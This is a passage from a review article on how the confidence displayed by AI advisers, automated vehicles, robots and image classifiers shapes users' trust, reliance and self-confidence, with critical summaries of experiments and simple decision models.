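A confident error can reasonably reduce trust more than a hesitant one, because it is stronger evidence that the adviser is overconfident. Suppose a user thinks a system is either right as often as its display indicates or right 65% of the time whatever it displays. An error after "95% sure" has a 5% chance under the first possibility and a 35% chance under the second, so it favours the second by seven to one. An error after "70% sure" has a 30% chance under the first and a 35% chance under the second, so it barely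 favours the second. A right answer after "95% sure" favours the first by only about 1.5 to one, and it takes roughly five of them to offset one confident error.

Expectancy violation, the reaction to a gap between expectation and outcome, is a different explanation. A statement of confidence sets the expectation, so a confident failure seems worse because it breaks a stronger promise. The simplest version scores each reaction as

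reaction = y − c

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. An error after "95% sure" scores −0.95 and an error after "65% sure" scores −0.65. Over many cases, the average reaction is the system's accuracy minus its mean stated confidence, which is the average gap from the previous section with its sign reversed. People should therefore have no average reaction to a matched system, even one that is usually wrong. Since people obviously also care how often a system is right, expectancy violation can only be part of the explanation. People may also feel a bad surprise more strongly than a good one, which this formula leaves out.

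The two explanations predict the same results in most experiments. To separate them, a researcher could tell participants the system's true reliability at each level of confidence before they start. Participants would then learn nothing new about the system from a confident error, but the error would still break the promise implied by the system's stated confidence. If trust fell further after confident errors than after hesitant ones, expectancy violation would be the better explanation.

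Statements of intent can set expectations in the same way. Capiola and colleagues (2023) studied autonomous agents' stated intent together with their behaviour.

### How a system's confidence changes the user's own

The user's self-confidence, the other side of the rule, can also change. *As Confidence Aligns*, an experiment by Li and colleagues, tested this with 270 people in the United States. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and hours worked per week, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. For the middle stage, Li and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was right 80% of the time and showed 80.4% confidence on average, so its confidence closely matched its accuracy overall.

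On every case, participants gave their own answer and self-confidence before they saw the AI's. A change in self-confidence therefore couldn't come from the AI's answer to the same case, and had to carry over from earlier ones. Half the participants learned after each case whether the answers were right. The AI also had one of three roles:

- **Adviser:** participants could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.
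- **Peer:** the more confident of the two answers became the joint decision.
- **Decision-maker:** the AI's answer always stood, and participants only watched.

The researchers measured how far each person's mean self-confidence was from 80.4%. The average distance fell by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, and was still 0.30 standard deviations below its starting level after the AI was removed. Some people's self-confidence rose towards the AI's and others' fell towards it, so the AI did not simply make everyone more confident. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly between stages.

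Feedback weakened people's shift towards the AI's confidence. Without feedback, the distance between their confidence and the AI's fell by 0.53 standard deviations in the second stage and was still 0.41 below its starting point in the third. With feedback, the distance fell by 0.32 in the second stage, and the remaining reduction of 0.18 in the third was not statistically significant. The AI's role made no significant difference, and even people who only watched the AI decide moved towards its confidence.

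Whether the shift helped depended on a person's initial confidence. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's 80.4% took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same movement helped them. The remaining 44 were underconfident, so becoming more confident could help them at first but hurt if they went too far.

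The adviser role also allowed the researchers to compare people's confidence before and after they saw the AI's answer. Their mean confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points in first answers and by 3.0 points in final decisions. Participants seem to have adopted some of the AI's certainty along with its answers, since the difference was smaller for decisions that agreed with the AI than for those that did not.

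The main weakness of the experiment is that every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence. No group completed all three stages without an AI or saw an AI with 65% confidence. Some of the convergence could therefore come from practice, if people's self-confidence tends to settle near the same level once they get used to a task. A stronger test would vary the partner's confidence while keeping its accuracy the same, as research on pairs of people has done.

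### Matching between people

If two football referees disagree about whether the ball crossed the line, they might go with whoever is surer. This works only if both mean the same thing by "sure". In *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, the doctoral thesis that preceded Bang and colleagues' 2017 paper, Bang (2015) tested how people deal with this problem. Pairs of men judged which of two brief displays contained a higher-contrast target and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When they worked together, the more confident answer became the joint decision.

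In the first experiment, 30 pairs did the task both together and separately. Partners' mean confidence was closer when they worked together, and the correlation between them, adjusted for accuracy, rose from 0.28 to 0.69. Each person's confidence also followed their partner's from the previous trial, but only when they worked together. The difference in partners' accuracy was slightly larger when they worked together, so they had not become more alike in skill. Average confidence barely changed, so they were not competing to sound surer either.

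Bang found through modelling that matching confidence is a good strategy when partners are equally accurate or cannot judge which of them is better, but it works badly when one is much better. If one person is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and both express 70% confidence on average, their average confidence no longer shows whose judgment deserves more weight. In Li and colleagues' study, the participants and the AI differed in accuracy by about this much.

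*Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, a 2025 follow-up by Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, tested whether people who match a partner's confidence feel more or less sure, or only report it. In two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, participants judged, for example, which of two boxes held more dots. They worked alongside computer-generated partners they believed were earlier participants. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%.

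Each participant did two sessions. One gave no feedback and paid people for reporting their confidence accurately, so a partner's confidence was useful mainly as a hint about how hard the task was. Friedemann and colleagues call this an informational influence. In the other session, participants got feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer became the joint decision. This gave them a social, or normative, reason to match their partner's confidence, since a person who always reported less would have no influence on the joint decision.

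Participants reported more confidence with the more confident partner, by 4.5 and 5.7 points in the two informational sessions and by 7.4 and 7.5 points in the two normative ones. The partner's confidence affected their reports about as much as being right or wrong did, since they were only about five points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

To find out how confident participants privately felt, the researchers sometimes let them look at an easier version of the display before making a final choice, since people who are less sure should look again more often. In the informational sessions, participants tended to look again more often with the less confident partner, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. In the normative sessions, they did so slightly more often with the more confident partner. A trial-by-trial analysis gave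 clearer evidence. At the same reported confidence, participants in the normative sessions looked again more often with the more confident partner, which suggests they had reported more confidence than they felt. The informational sessions showed no such difference.

The shift towards the AI in Li and colleagues' experiment looks more informational than normative. A peer AI gave participants the same reason to raise their reported confidence as the joint decisions did in Friedemann and colleagues' normative sessions, but it produced no larger shift than an AI they only watched. The shift was also strongest without feedback, when participants had the least to judge themselves by, and it continued after the AI was gone and there was nobody to match. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that people were imitating the AI, deliberately or not.

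### The rule with both sides moving

If self-confidence moves towards the system's, the decision rule needs another term. Let m be the system's mean stated confidence and w the fraction of the distance that the user's self-confidence moves towards it. The user then follows the system when

b(c) > s + w(m − s)

and the display affects both sides.

A user who becomes overconfident can, by chance, offset C's overconfidence and improve the team's results. C's mean confidence is 87.4%, so a user whose self-confidence starts at 65% has to move only about 22% of the way towards C's before passing 70%. From then on, the user overrules C on the harder cases, and the team gets 80 right instead of 70.

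A user's self-confidence can move towards the confidence that a system shows, and this can do harm even when the system is well matched. Suppose a system is right on 90% of one set of 50 cases and 70% of another 50, and shows exactly those figures. A user who is right 65% of the time should follow it on every case, which gets 80 of the 100 right. But if the user's self-confidence moves from 65% more than a third of the way towards the system's mean confidence of 80%, it passes 70%, and the user starts to overrule the system on the second set. The team then gets 77.5 right on average. Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this loss, because the user compares the system's confidence with their own, which the system has raised.

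Li and colleagues found a pattern that fits this second example. Among the 90 people who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence more often stuck with a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34). They were also less often misled when the AI was wrong (−0.23), but their final accuracy was lower (−0.22). These correlations are modest and don't show that the AI's confidence caused the errors, since some people may have been badly calibrated from the start.

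The ratings in Friedemann and colleagues' study suggest that people's self-confidence and their estimate of a partner's accuracy can also move separately. Participants recognised that one partner was more confident but did not rate that partner as significantly more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had told them that both partners were about as good as they were. Their own reported confidence still rose. If a machine's confidence display raised users' private self-confidence in the same way, without raising their estimate of the machine's accuracy, the rule predicts that they would follow a more confident machine less.

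## Experiments with vehicles, robots and aircraft

The decision rule in the previous section requires the system's confidence on each case, but people who operate automated equipment often know only its overall reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots do better with the extra information. The decision aid was a neural network that helped pilots detect and respond to in-flight icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving-base simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

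Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But nobody flew with a distorted display, or with a random one like the voice in Carter and colleagues' periscope study, so some of the benefit may have come from having any display on the panel to keep the pilots alert.

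The display also led to some disuse. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right. Whether this strategy pays depends on how often low-confidence advice is right. Call that share r, and suppose there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. If a low-confidence signal makes a user reject an extra fraction x of the right advice and an extra fraction y of the wrong advice, their accuracy on those cases changes by

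change = (1 − r)y − rx

If the aid is right 60% of the time, the share of wrong advice that users reject has to rise 1.5 times as much as the share of right advice they reject for accuracy to stay the same. A user who rejects an extra 20% of both right and wrong advice loses four points of accuracy. Low confidence is a reason to check the advice, but rejecting it without checking lowers accuracy whenever the aid is still right more than half the time.

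*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send in 200 simulated missions, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An aid recommended the right one 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, a label described the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, and the other 64 saw no label. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, apparently because their gains and losses cancelled out.

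The students used the labels. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, they accepted less of its right advice (x in the formula) and rejected more of its wrong advice (y). They also took longer and found the work harder. In half the missions, the aid showed more of its reasoning, which improved accuracy. But the labels were no more useful in those missions, even though a low-confidence label should help most when the user has something to check.

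The pilots may have done better because they could try a response, see it fail and reverse it, while the students made one choice per mission and had at most 25 seconds to make it. The pilots were also experts at the task.

### Warnings that cry wolf

Automated cars usually express low confidence as a warning. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) tested a notice that told drivers to be especially vigilant because they might soon have to take over. The notice was milder than a takeover request, which requires the driver to take control. The 34 volunteers each spent 32 minutes on a simulated highway, with 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane.

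The researchers varied three things between drivers. The first was the match between confidence and competence, which they defined as the number of actual failures divided by the number of notices. The second was the consequence of a failure, with the car drifting towards either a busy lane or a wide shoulder. The third was whether drivers could see why the car had started to drift (detectability).

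Drivers judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, but they were least likely to take over before a drift began when the match was low and the cause of the drift was hard to see. Some drivers in those conditions also responded later. When every notice came before a real failure, fewer drivers responded late. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn from false alarms to ignore the next warning.

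Waiting can be sensible, though. Suppose that taking over early costs the driver k in effort and interruption, that a drift they aren't ready for costs L, and that a share p of notices precede a drift. Taking over early pays when

pL > k

If L is five times k, responding to a notice is worthwhile only when more than one notice in five is justified. A driver who ignores notices that are right 10% of the time may therefore have well-calibrated trust in them. The same rule predicts more early takeovers when the car would drift into traffic, because L is larger. In the experiment, however, early takeovers were rarest with low match and low detectability, whatever the consequence. Perhaps the volunteers didn't take simulated danger seriously. The study may also have been too small to detect the difference, since its three two-level factors made eight conditions with about four drivers in each.

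The match is also hard to separate from other changes. A ratio of failures to notices can fall because there are fewer failures or more notices. The low-match drivers would then have had a more reliable car or more interruptions, either of which could slow people's reactions.

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts studied a confidence display that was accurate only some of the time. Drivers in their simulator experiment made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the car more, when the displayed confidence matched the car's reliability. This is the most direct support for matching among the vehicle experiments, although only 20 people took part. Correct decisions are a better measure than speed, because a driver who takes over at every warning may be fast but often wrong.

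In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) found no such effect on trust. Their 61 drivers spent 35 minutes in a simulated highly automated car and could play games on a tablet. A strip of lights around the cockpit was green in normal driving, orange when the car detected a potential problem that it could handle, and red when the driver had to take over. For about half the drivers, the lights always matched what was happening on the road. The others had four false orange alerts on uneventful stretches, and their lights stayed green when the car braked for a slow truck and a deer.

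Every driver also experienced one real failure, either a minute into the drive or near its end. The lane markings disappeared for 350 metres and the car zigzagged, moving up to 1.2 metres sideways.

Drivers rated their trust and their understanding of the car from 0 to 100 throughout the drive. Inconsistent lights had no significant overall effect on trust, but drivers did notice them. At the false alerts, ratings of understanding were lower than in normal driving, by 16 points among people who had the early failure and 25 among people who had the late one. The zigzag lowered trust by 17 points when it came early and 26 when it came late. Trust grew over the drive among people who had not yet seen a failure, but among those who had seen one in the first minutes, it recovered somewhat and then stopped growing.

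Manchon and colleagues conclude that the car's performance affects trust far more than its feedback does. Their design favours that conclusion, because the misleading lights never had bad consequences. The false alerts came when nothing was happening, and the car handled the truck and the deer safely, so the green light was arguably right both times. During the zigzag, the lights were orange for everyone, so no driver saw the car show green and then fail. That would have been the closest equivalent of the confident but wrong adviser in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

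The lights also affected drivers' behaviour without measurably changing their trust. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked up from their games to the road when the lights turned orange, even during the false alerts.

Drivers can also learn a car's reliability without any display. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants watched videos of a system that was right 70%, 80% or 95% of the time. They weren't told these figures, but they trusted the 95% system most. People who had first learned to trust the system too much corrected themselves within about two videos, faster than people who had learned to trust it too little. If drivers pick up average reliability this quickly, a confidence display is mainly useful for showing when the next failure is likely.

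### Robots that report their own ability

With some robots, a person can take over the steering at any moment and hand it back, so their reliance can be observed from second to second. Kaniarasu and colleagues proposed measures of whether an operator's trust follows the robot's performance in real time. A robot would need such measures before it could adjust its signals to the operator's trust. Their two-page paper covers only measurement and gives no evidence on how people respond to a robot's confidence.

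*The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information*, by Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, describes an earlier experiment by Desai and colleagues. Participants supervised a moving robot, helped it past obstacles and sometimes had to click circles on a screen. Those who could see the robot's confidence switched more often between full and partial autonomy. They took over some of the control when the displayed confidence dropped, even though the robot's reliability had not changed.

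*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) came closer to the two-by-two design. In the study, 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris that threw it off course and craters that ended the task. They could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, and could switch at any time. Before some of the drives, they saw a message that rated the robot's confidence in reaching the goal as very bad, bad, fair, good or very good.

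The researchers varied both the driving and the reports:

- **Driving:** the good robots always followed a policy computed for the grid. The poor ones followed it half the time and otherwise moved at random.
- **Reports:** informed reports came from 100 simulated drives on the same grid. Random reports were equally likely to be any of the five phrases.

Each participant had one kind of driving and one kind of report throughout, and also did a set of drives without any report.

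The informed reports were calculated by comparing the simulated scores above zero with those below it, so they were not simple estimates of the chance of success. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for each move. Suppose a successful drive earns 70 points overall and a crash loses 115. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time then has an expected gain of 42 points and an expected loss of 46, which would put it near the middle of the scale. Participants would read "fair", which the instructions explained as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, although the robot would succeed more often than it failed.

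A second problem affects the poor drivers, the robots that moved at random half the time. Conlon and colleagues describe running the simulations with the good driving policy. If the poor drivers gave the same reports as the good ones, their "informed" reports were overconfident, and only the good drivers with informed reports were a matched system.

Participants drove much more of the route themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence. Conlon and colleagues measured this with

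control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

which is +1 when the robot does all the driving and −1 when the participant does. People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a random report could lead to either misuse or disuse. They still let the robot do some of the driving after a bad report, which may have made sense given how the study paid them. Driving 30 moves by hand cost 3 bonus points and a failed task cost 5, so even someone certain of driving safely should have let the robot do all of it unless its chance of failure was above 60%.

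Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none. The paper calls this a moderate effect and gives a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22. Its test results imply a V of about 0.15, which is small. Participants also gave up on more tasks when they had a report. Informed reports raised trust slightly but not significantly, while good driving raised it by at least one standard deviation.

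For failures and trust, Conlon and colleagues tested informed reports against no report but not against random reports, although they plotted the random ones too. The result supports giving people a report, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the report's accuracy. The tests also seem to have counted each drive as if it came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

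*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes another study of the same reporting method, in which people supervised a simulated delivery robot with or without reports. Those with reports trusted the robot slightly more. The paper interprets this small increase as a sign that the reports calibrated people's expectations for a difficult task and did not just impress them. But the increase would also be small if the reports had little effect. A better test would include a robot that deserved less trust and check whether the reports lowered people's trust in it.

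*How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), a master's thesis, tested a robot whose stated confidence matched its reliability on average but not case by case. The 66 participants directed a search-and-rescue robot through a damaged building in the game platform Roblox and decided what medical help each victim needed. The robot's recommendations were right 70% of the time, which participants learned during training. In one of two missions, the robot gave its confidence in each recommendation. These figures averaged 70%, but Wolff randomised them from victim to victim, so they did not distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

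Unsurprisingly, such confidence had little effect on trust. Mean trust on a seven-point scale was 5.34 with confidence and 5.20 without in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. The abstract reports higher trust with confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants followed about 70% of the robot's recommendations, whether or not these came with stated confidence, and the robot was right equally often. Wolff takes this match as evidence that their reliance was well calibrated, but it doesn't show whether they followed the right recommendations. Someone who accepts only the correct 70% makes no mistakes, while someone who accepts 70% at random judges the advice correctly only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. These two people would have the same reliance rate but different values of d′, the measure described earlier.

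### Confidence shown or withheld

Other studies simply compare having a confidence display with having none. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers a symbol when a simulated automated car was uncertain and showed others no symbol. Every driver experienced both high and low reliability while also doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something at its current speed. They were also more aware of the situation and knew more about the system's fallibility.

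Beller and colleagues compared a car that displays a symbol when it is uncertain with one that never does. Drivers trusted the car with the symbol more, even though the symbol reminded them that the car could fail. This doesn't mean that low confidence raises trust, because a driver could prefer the car with the symbol overall but trust it less whenever the symbol appears.

*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared high and low displayed confidence. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a road at night in front of a driverless car. In two of the four conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car signalled its confidence by braking, speeding up slightly and then stopping, and it moved more sharply when its confidence was meant to be low.

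People felt safer and trusted the car more when its confidence was high. The percentages were invented and the car always stopped. When it used the screen, it also braked in the same steady way every time, so only the stated confidence changed while reliability stayed fixed. The results therefore provide little evidence about matching. Under expectancy violation, a car that shows 20% and then stops should be a pleasant surprise, but each person encountered it only once and could not learn how well its percentages predicted whether it would stop.

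It is also unclear what the 20% referred to. Luo and colleagues wanted the car to show how confident it was about the pedestrian's intentions, and they had it stop as a precaution when that confidence was low. Such a car can be 20% sure that someone wants to cross and almost certain to stop for them. The pedestrian needs to know how likely the car is to stop. One participant said they would cross at 90% but wait at 20%, and four thought the figure was the car's battery level.

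Participants preferred the screen to the movement signals, but those conditions also differed in how the car braked. A steady stop may be more reassuring than one in which the car speeds up again, whatever the screen shows. In fact, the car with the screen seemed more confident on average even at 20%. Every condition communicated the car's confidence, so the study can't show whether pedestrians would be better off without that information.

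### What small simulator studies can support

Small studies can detect only large effects. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest true difference that a standard test will detect 80% of the time, in standard deviations, is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with and without updated confidence | 15 | 1.0 |
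| Drivers with high-match and low-match notices | about 17 | 1.0 |
| Drivers with consistent and inconsistent lights | about 30 | 0.7 |
| Students with and without confidence labels | about 65 | 0.5 |

Measuring each person many times makes their average more precise, but 28 approaches by 15 pilots still show how only 15 people fly. Designs in which everyone sees every condition are more sensitive because they compare each person with themselves. With 26 participants, Luo and colleagues could detect differences of about 0.55 standard deviations in how much each person's ratings changed.

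The lack of a significant effect in Manchon and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence that inconsistent lights do not affect trust. If the true effect were a third of a standard deviation, a study of that size would miss it about three times in four. The null result from the 131 students is stronger evidence, but a study with that many participants would still miss a small benefit.

Significant results from small groups, by contrast, tend to overstate the effect. With 15 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the expected direction overstates it by at least half. The pilots' display may well have helped, but a larger study would probably find a smaller benefit. The best-supported finding is that people change their behaviour when displayed confidence drops, because it appears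 in the student experiment, Desai and colleagues' robot study and Conlon and colleagues' larger sample.

Simulators also have far more failures than real roads, which changes how often a warning is justified. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe stretches. In a simulator where half the stretches end in failure, 95% of its warnings are justified. On a road where one stretch in a thousand ends in failure, fewer than 2% of the same system's warnings are justified. Drivers who learned to respect the warnings in the simulator could have good reason to ignore them on the road. A short study with frequent failures may greatly underestimate the cry-wolf problem.

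### Timing and visible hazards

Verame and colleagues' own experiment used a desk task, where the timing can be much easier. They gave 60 people a program that appeared to convert handwriting into typed text, and showed some of them its confidence in each document on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The researchers had written the program's mistakes themselves. Documents contained 2.3 wrong characters on average at "very low" confidence and 0.16 at "very high", so the displayed confidence roughly matched the program's accuracy. Using the program took time that participants could have spent earning money on a separate grammar task. People used the program more when they could see its confidence.

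Finished documents waited in a queue. A participant could check one, accept it unread or leave it for later, and a confidence label was as useful after a minute as after a second. A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second. For its driver, a perfectly matched warning is useful only if

time from warning to hazard > time the driver needs to take over

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the time needed to take over control varies a great deal from driver to driver, so no single warning time suits everyone. Designers can give drivers more time by having the car warn earlier, but the car then has less information about what is ahead, and more of its warnings will be false. Earlier warnings can therefore make the car's stated confidence a poorer match for its reliability. An image classifier doesn't face this trade-off,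 because it gives the label and its confidence together and the photograph stays on the screen.

Conlon and colleagues warn that a confidence report given before a long task can become outdated and lead people to push a robot beyond its abilities. Luo and colleagues' car showed one fixed confidence percentage from the moment it began to brake, although a real car's estimate would change as it tracked the pedestrian. McGuirl and Sarter gave their pilots a confidence display that updated continually, which avoided this problem.

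The driver may also be looking elsewhere when the signal appears. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull compared three-stage feedback about a car's confidence through sound and images, the same feedback through images only, and no feedback. The results suggest that drivers took over better with sound and images than with images only or no feedback. Two displays with the same calibration can therefore differ in value if only one reaches a driver who is looking at a tablet.

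Drivers who can't see a hazard have only the car's notice to go on, while those who can see the lane markings fading can prepare to steer whatever confidence the car displays. A mismatch between displayed confidence and reliability should therefore matter most when the hazard is hard to see. Tijerina and colleagues' results fit this, since drivers took over early least often when the notices were poorly matched and the causes of the failures were hard to see.

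Hidden hazards also make a mismatch harder to discover. In interviews after the drive, participants in Manchon and colleagues' study often said they had understood the lights even when there was nothing to understand, because they assumed the car had detected something they had missed. If no incident follows an orange light, the light may have been a false alarm or a correct warning about a danger that never developed.

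Taking over early also removes evidence, because nobody then finds out whether the car would have drifted. A cautious driver who takes over at every notice could use the car for years without learning whether any notice was justified.

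## Experiments with image classifiers

People can usually spot mistakes much more easily in an image classifier's labels than in a car's warnings, so participants in classifier experiments can check every answer if they have time. Researchers connected with the US Air Force Research Laboratory have run a series of these experiments online, including those that most clearly use the two-by-two grid of reliability and stated confidence.

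### Green and yellow borders

Participants in these studies see a page of 15 photographs of cats, dogs and sometimes other small mammals. The classifier's label appears under each photograph, and a border shows its confidence, green for 80% or more and yellow for less. Participants correct wrong labels with a drop-down menu. In most of the studies, a page lasts 18 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per photograph, and each label still wrong at the end costs the participant 25 cents.

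The first study to test all four combinations of high and low reliability and confidence was run in 2024 with 23 participants, who each completed five pages with each of four image classifiers. The reliable classifiers labelled 14 of the 15 photographs on each page correctly, and the unreliable ones labelled 10 correctly. A yellow border signalled that a classifier was uncertain. The confident classifiers showed one border per page, and the unconfident ones showed five.

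The unreliable, confident classifier made five errors per page but showed only one yellow border, so at least four of its errors had green borders. At most 10 of its 14 green-bordered labels (71%) were correct, although green meant at least 80% confidence.

| Classifier | Errors per page | Yellow borders per page | Fewest errors with a green border | Participants' score above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
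| **Reliable, confident** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| **Reliable, unconfident** | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6.2 |
| **Unreliable, confident** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Unreliable, unconfident** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.9 |

The last column compares how many photographs were correctly labeled when participants finished. The gaps are derived from the study's test results and measured in standard errors of the difference, so a gap of about 2.6 or more is statistically significant. The interaction between reliability and confidence was also significant (F = 9.05, p = .004).

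Displayed confidence affected the score mainly when accuracy was low. A confident display raised the score by 0.4 with a reliable classifier but lowered it by 3.9 with an unreliable one, so the two conditions with the unreliable classifier account for more than 90% of the interaction.

The decision rule from earlier sections, in which users compare the system's confidence with their own, doesn't fit this task well. Almost everyone can tell a cat from a dog, so participants were limited by time rather than knowledge. The borders helped by showing them where to look first, and many wrote that they started with the images with yellow borders. Several found the confident but unreliable classifier the hardest to work with.

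The yellow borders closed roughly three fifths of the gap between participants' scores with the unreliable, confident classifier and their scores with the reliable ones. Participants should have done equally badly with both unreliable classifiers if they had ignored the borders, and as well with the unreliable, unconfident classifier as with the reliable ones if the borders had let them fix every error. Part of the remaining gap is probably unavoidable, because correcting five labels takes longer than correcting one.

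The design changed discrimination (how well the borders separated right labels from wrong ones) as well as the match between confidence and reliability. If the yellow borders fell on errors wherever possible, the AUC was a perfect 1 for the unreliable, unconfident classifier but 0.6 for the unreliable, confident one. Participants may have done worse with the confident one because it overstated its confidence, or because its yellow borders did not mark most of the errors. To test the match alone, an experimenter could leave every border in place and change only the percentage that green stands for.

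### Problems in the first study, and a replication

The 2024 study also had a scripting error in its most important condition, the one with the unreliable, confident classifier. On one page, the scoring program treated two wrong labels as right and penalised participants who corrected them. This could have lowered each participant's average score over the five pages by up to 0.4 photographs per page.

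Participants kept an average of $17.35 out of a possible $20, so they finished with about 11 wrong labels over 20 pages. Given the spacing of the scores in the table, the gap between the two unreliable classifiers can't have been more than about one photograph per page. If the researchers analysed the scores without correcting them, the scripting error could explain a substantial part of that gap.

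The results for decision time are weaker still. Participants corrected errors most slowly with the unreliable, confident classifier, but the difference was significant only when compared with the reliable, confident one. The interaction explained about 1% of the variance, but a study of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 10% or more.

Average correction time is also a flawed measure of trust. In a later study with the same task, Harris and colleagues report averages of more than nine seconds per correction, with five errors on each 18-second page. Five separate corrections of that length would take more than 45 seconds, so each time must be counted from when the page appears. People with more errors to correct will then have longer average times even if they trust the classifier just as much.

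Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, again had each participant work with classifiers that differed in accuracy and confidence, and this time also measured trust and trustworthiness. The effect of accuracy again depended on confidence. In most comparisons, people trusted the inaccurate, confident classifiers less, rated them as less trustworthy, performed worse with them and took longer. The replication makes the scripting error less worrying, because the researchers had planned to fix it before they measured trustworthiness.

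The result for trust is the opposite of what the confidence heuristic predicts. That heuristic led Price and Stone's students to prefer an overconfident financial adviser. The result fits the calibration hypothesis better, since participants could easily see the classifiers' mistakes. Lost money may also have contributed, because participants in the 2024 study saw their remaining bonus after every page, and an overconfident classifier that gives no warning of its errors would reduce that bonus.

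### Calibrated and uncalibrated models

Other studies in the series compare two kinds of image classifier. The researchers call an ordinary classifier an "uncalibrated classification model" because it tends to report high confidence even when it is wrong. A "calibrated classification model" is trained with a modified objective and also learns from images outside its categories, so that it can report low confidence on unfamiliar images. Unlike temperature scaling, this method changes how the model is trained.

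Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, assigned 130 people to either a calibrated or an uncalibrated model. Those with the calibrated model performed better. Over time, they also rated its performance and purpose more highly and became more willing to rely on it. The groups did not differ in their ratings of process, meaning how well they understood how the model worked.

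In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail and analyse what its participants wrote. Each participant saw ten pages of photographs, for 15 seconds each. All the photographs showed cats or dogs, and the models mislabelled about three per page.

The models were therefore right about 80% of the time, which is the level at which a border turns green. If the uncalibrated model showed green on every photograph, its borders were accurate on average, because green meant only "80% or more". Participants who used it never saw the much higher scores that such a model may compute internally. For them, the main fault was that the borders did not help them find the three errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of discrimination than for that of matching average confidence to accuracy.

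The written comments are consistent with this interpretation. Users of the calibrated model were at least four times as likely to mention that it was accurate when its confidence was high, and about half as likely to describe checking every image by hand. They wrote about trusting the model at least three times as often. One recalled losing much of the bonus before deciding to focus on the yellow borders.

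But they also described their model as "not ready" at least twice as often, perhaps because the yellow borders drew attention to its failures. The raters did not know which model each comment was about, which strengthens the analysis. However, the comparisons give percentages without counts, so a large increase could be a rise from one comment to four.

Each person in this experiment saw only one model, but Harris and colleagues describe another comparison in which people worked with both. People again performed better with the calibrated model, and they also decided faster and gave higher ratings for performance and purpose. Process ratings fell among people who started with the calibrated model and rose among those who started with the uncalibrated one, which suggests that people noticed how informative the borders were once they had something to compare them with.

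### When yellow marks every error

Harris and colleagues' own experiment kept confidence matching constant and varied the type of error. Each of the 130 participants worked through five pages of images labelled by a classifier. On every page, ten labels were correct and had green borders, and five were wrong and had yellow borders. For half the participants, the errors were cats labelled as dogs or dogs labelled as cats. For the other half, the classifier mislabelled animals, such as squirrels, that participants knew it had not learned to recognise.

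| | Cats and dogs mislabelled | Other animals mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors corrected per page, out of 5** | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| **Average time to a correction** | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| **Understanding of the process, out of 5** | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| **Willingness to rely on it, out of 7** | 3.51 | 3.60 |

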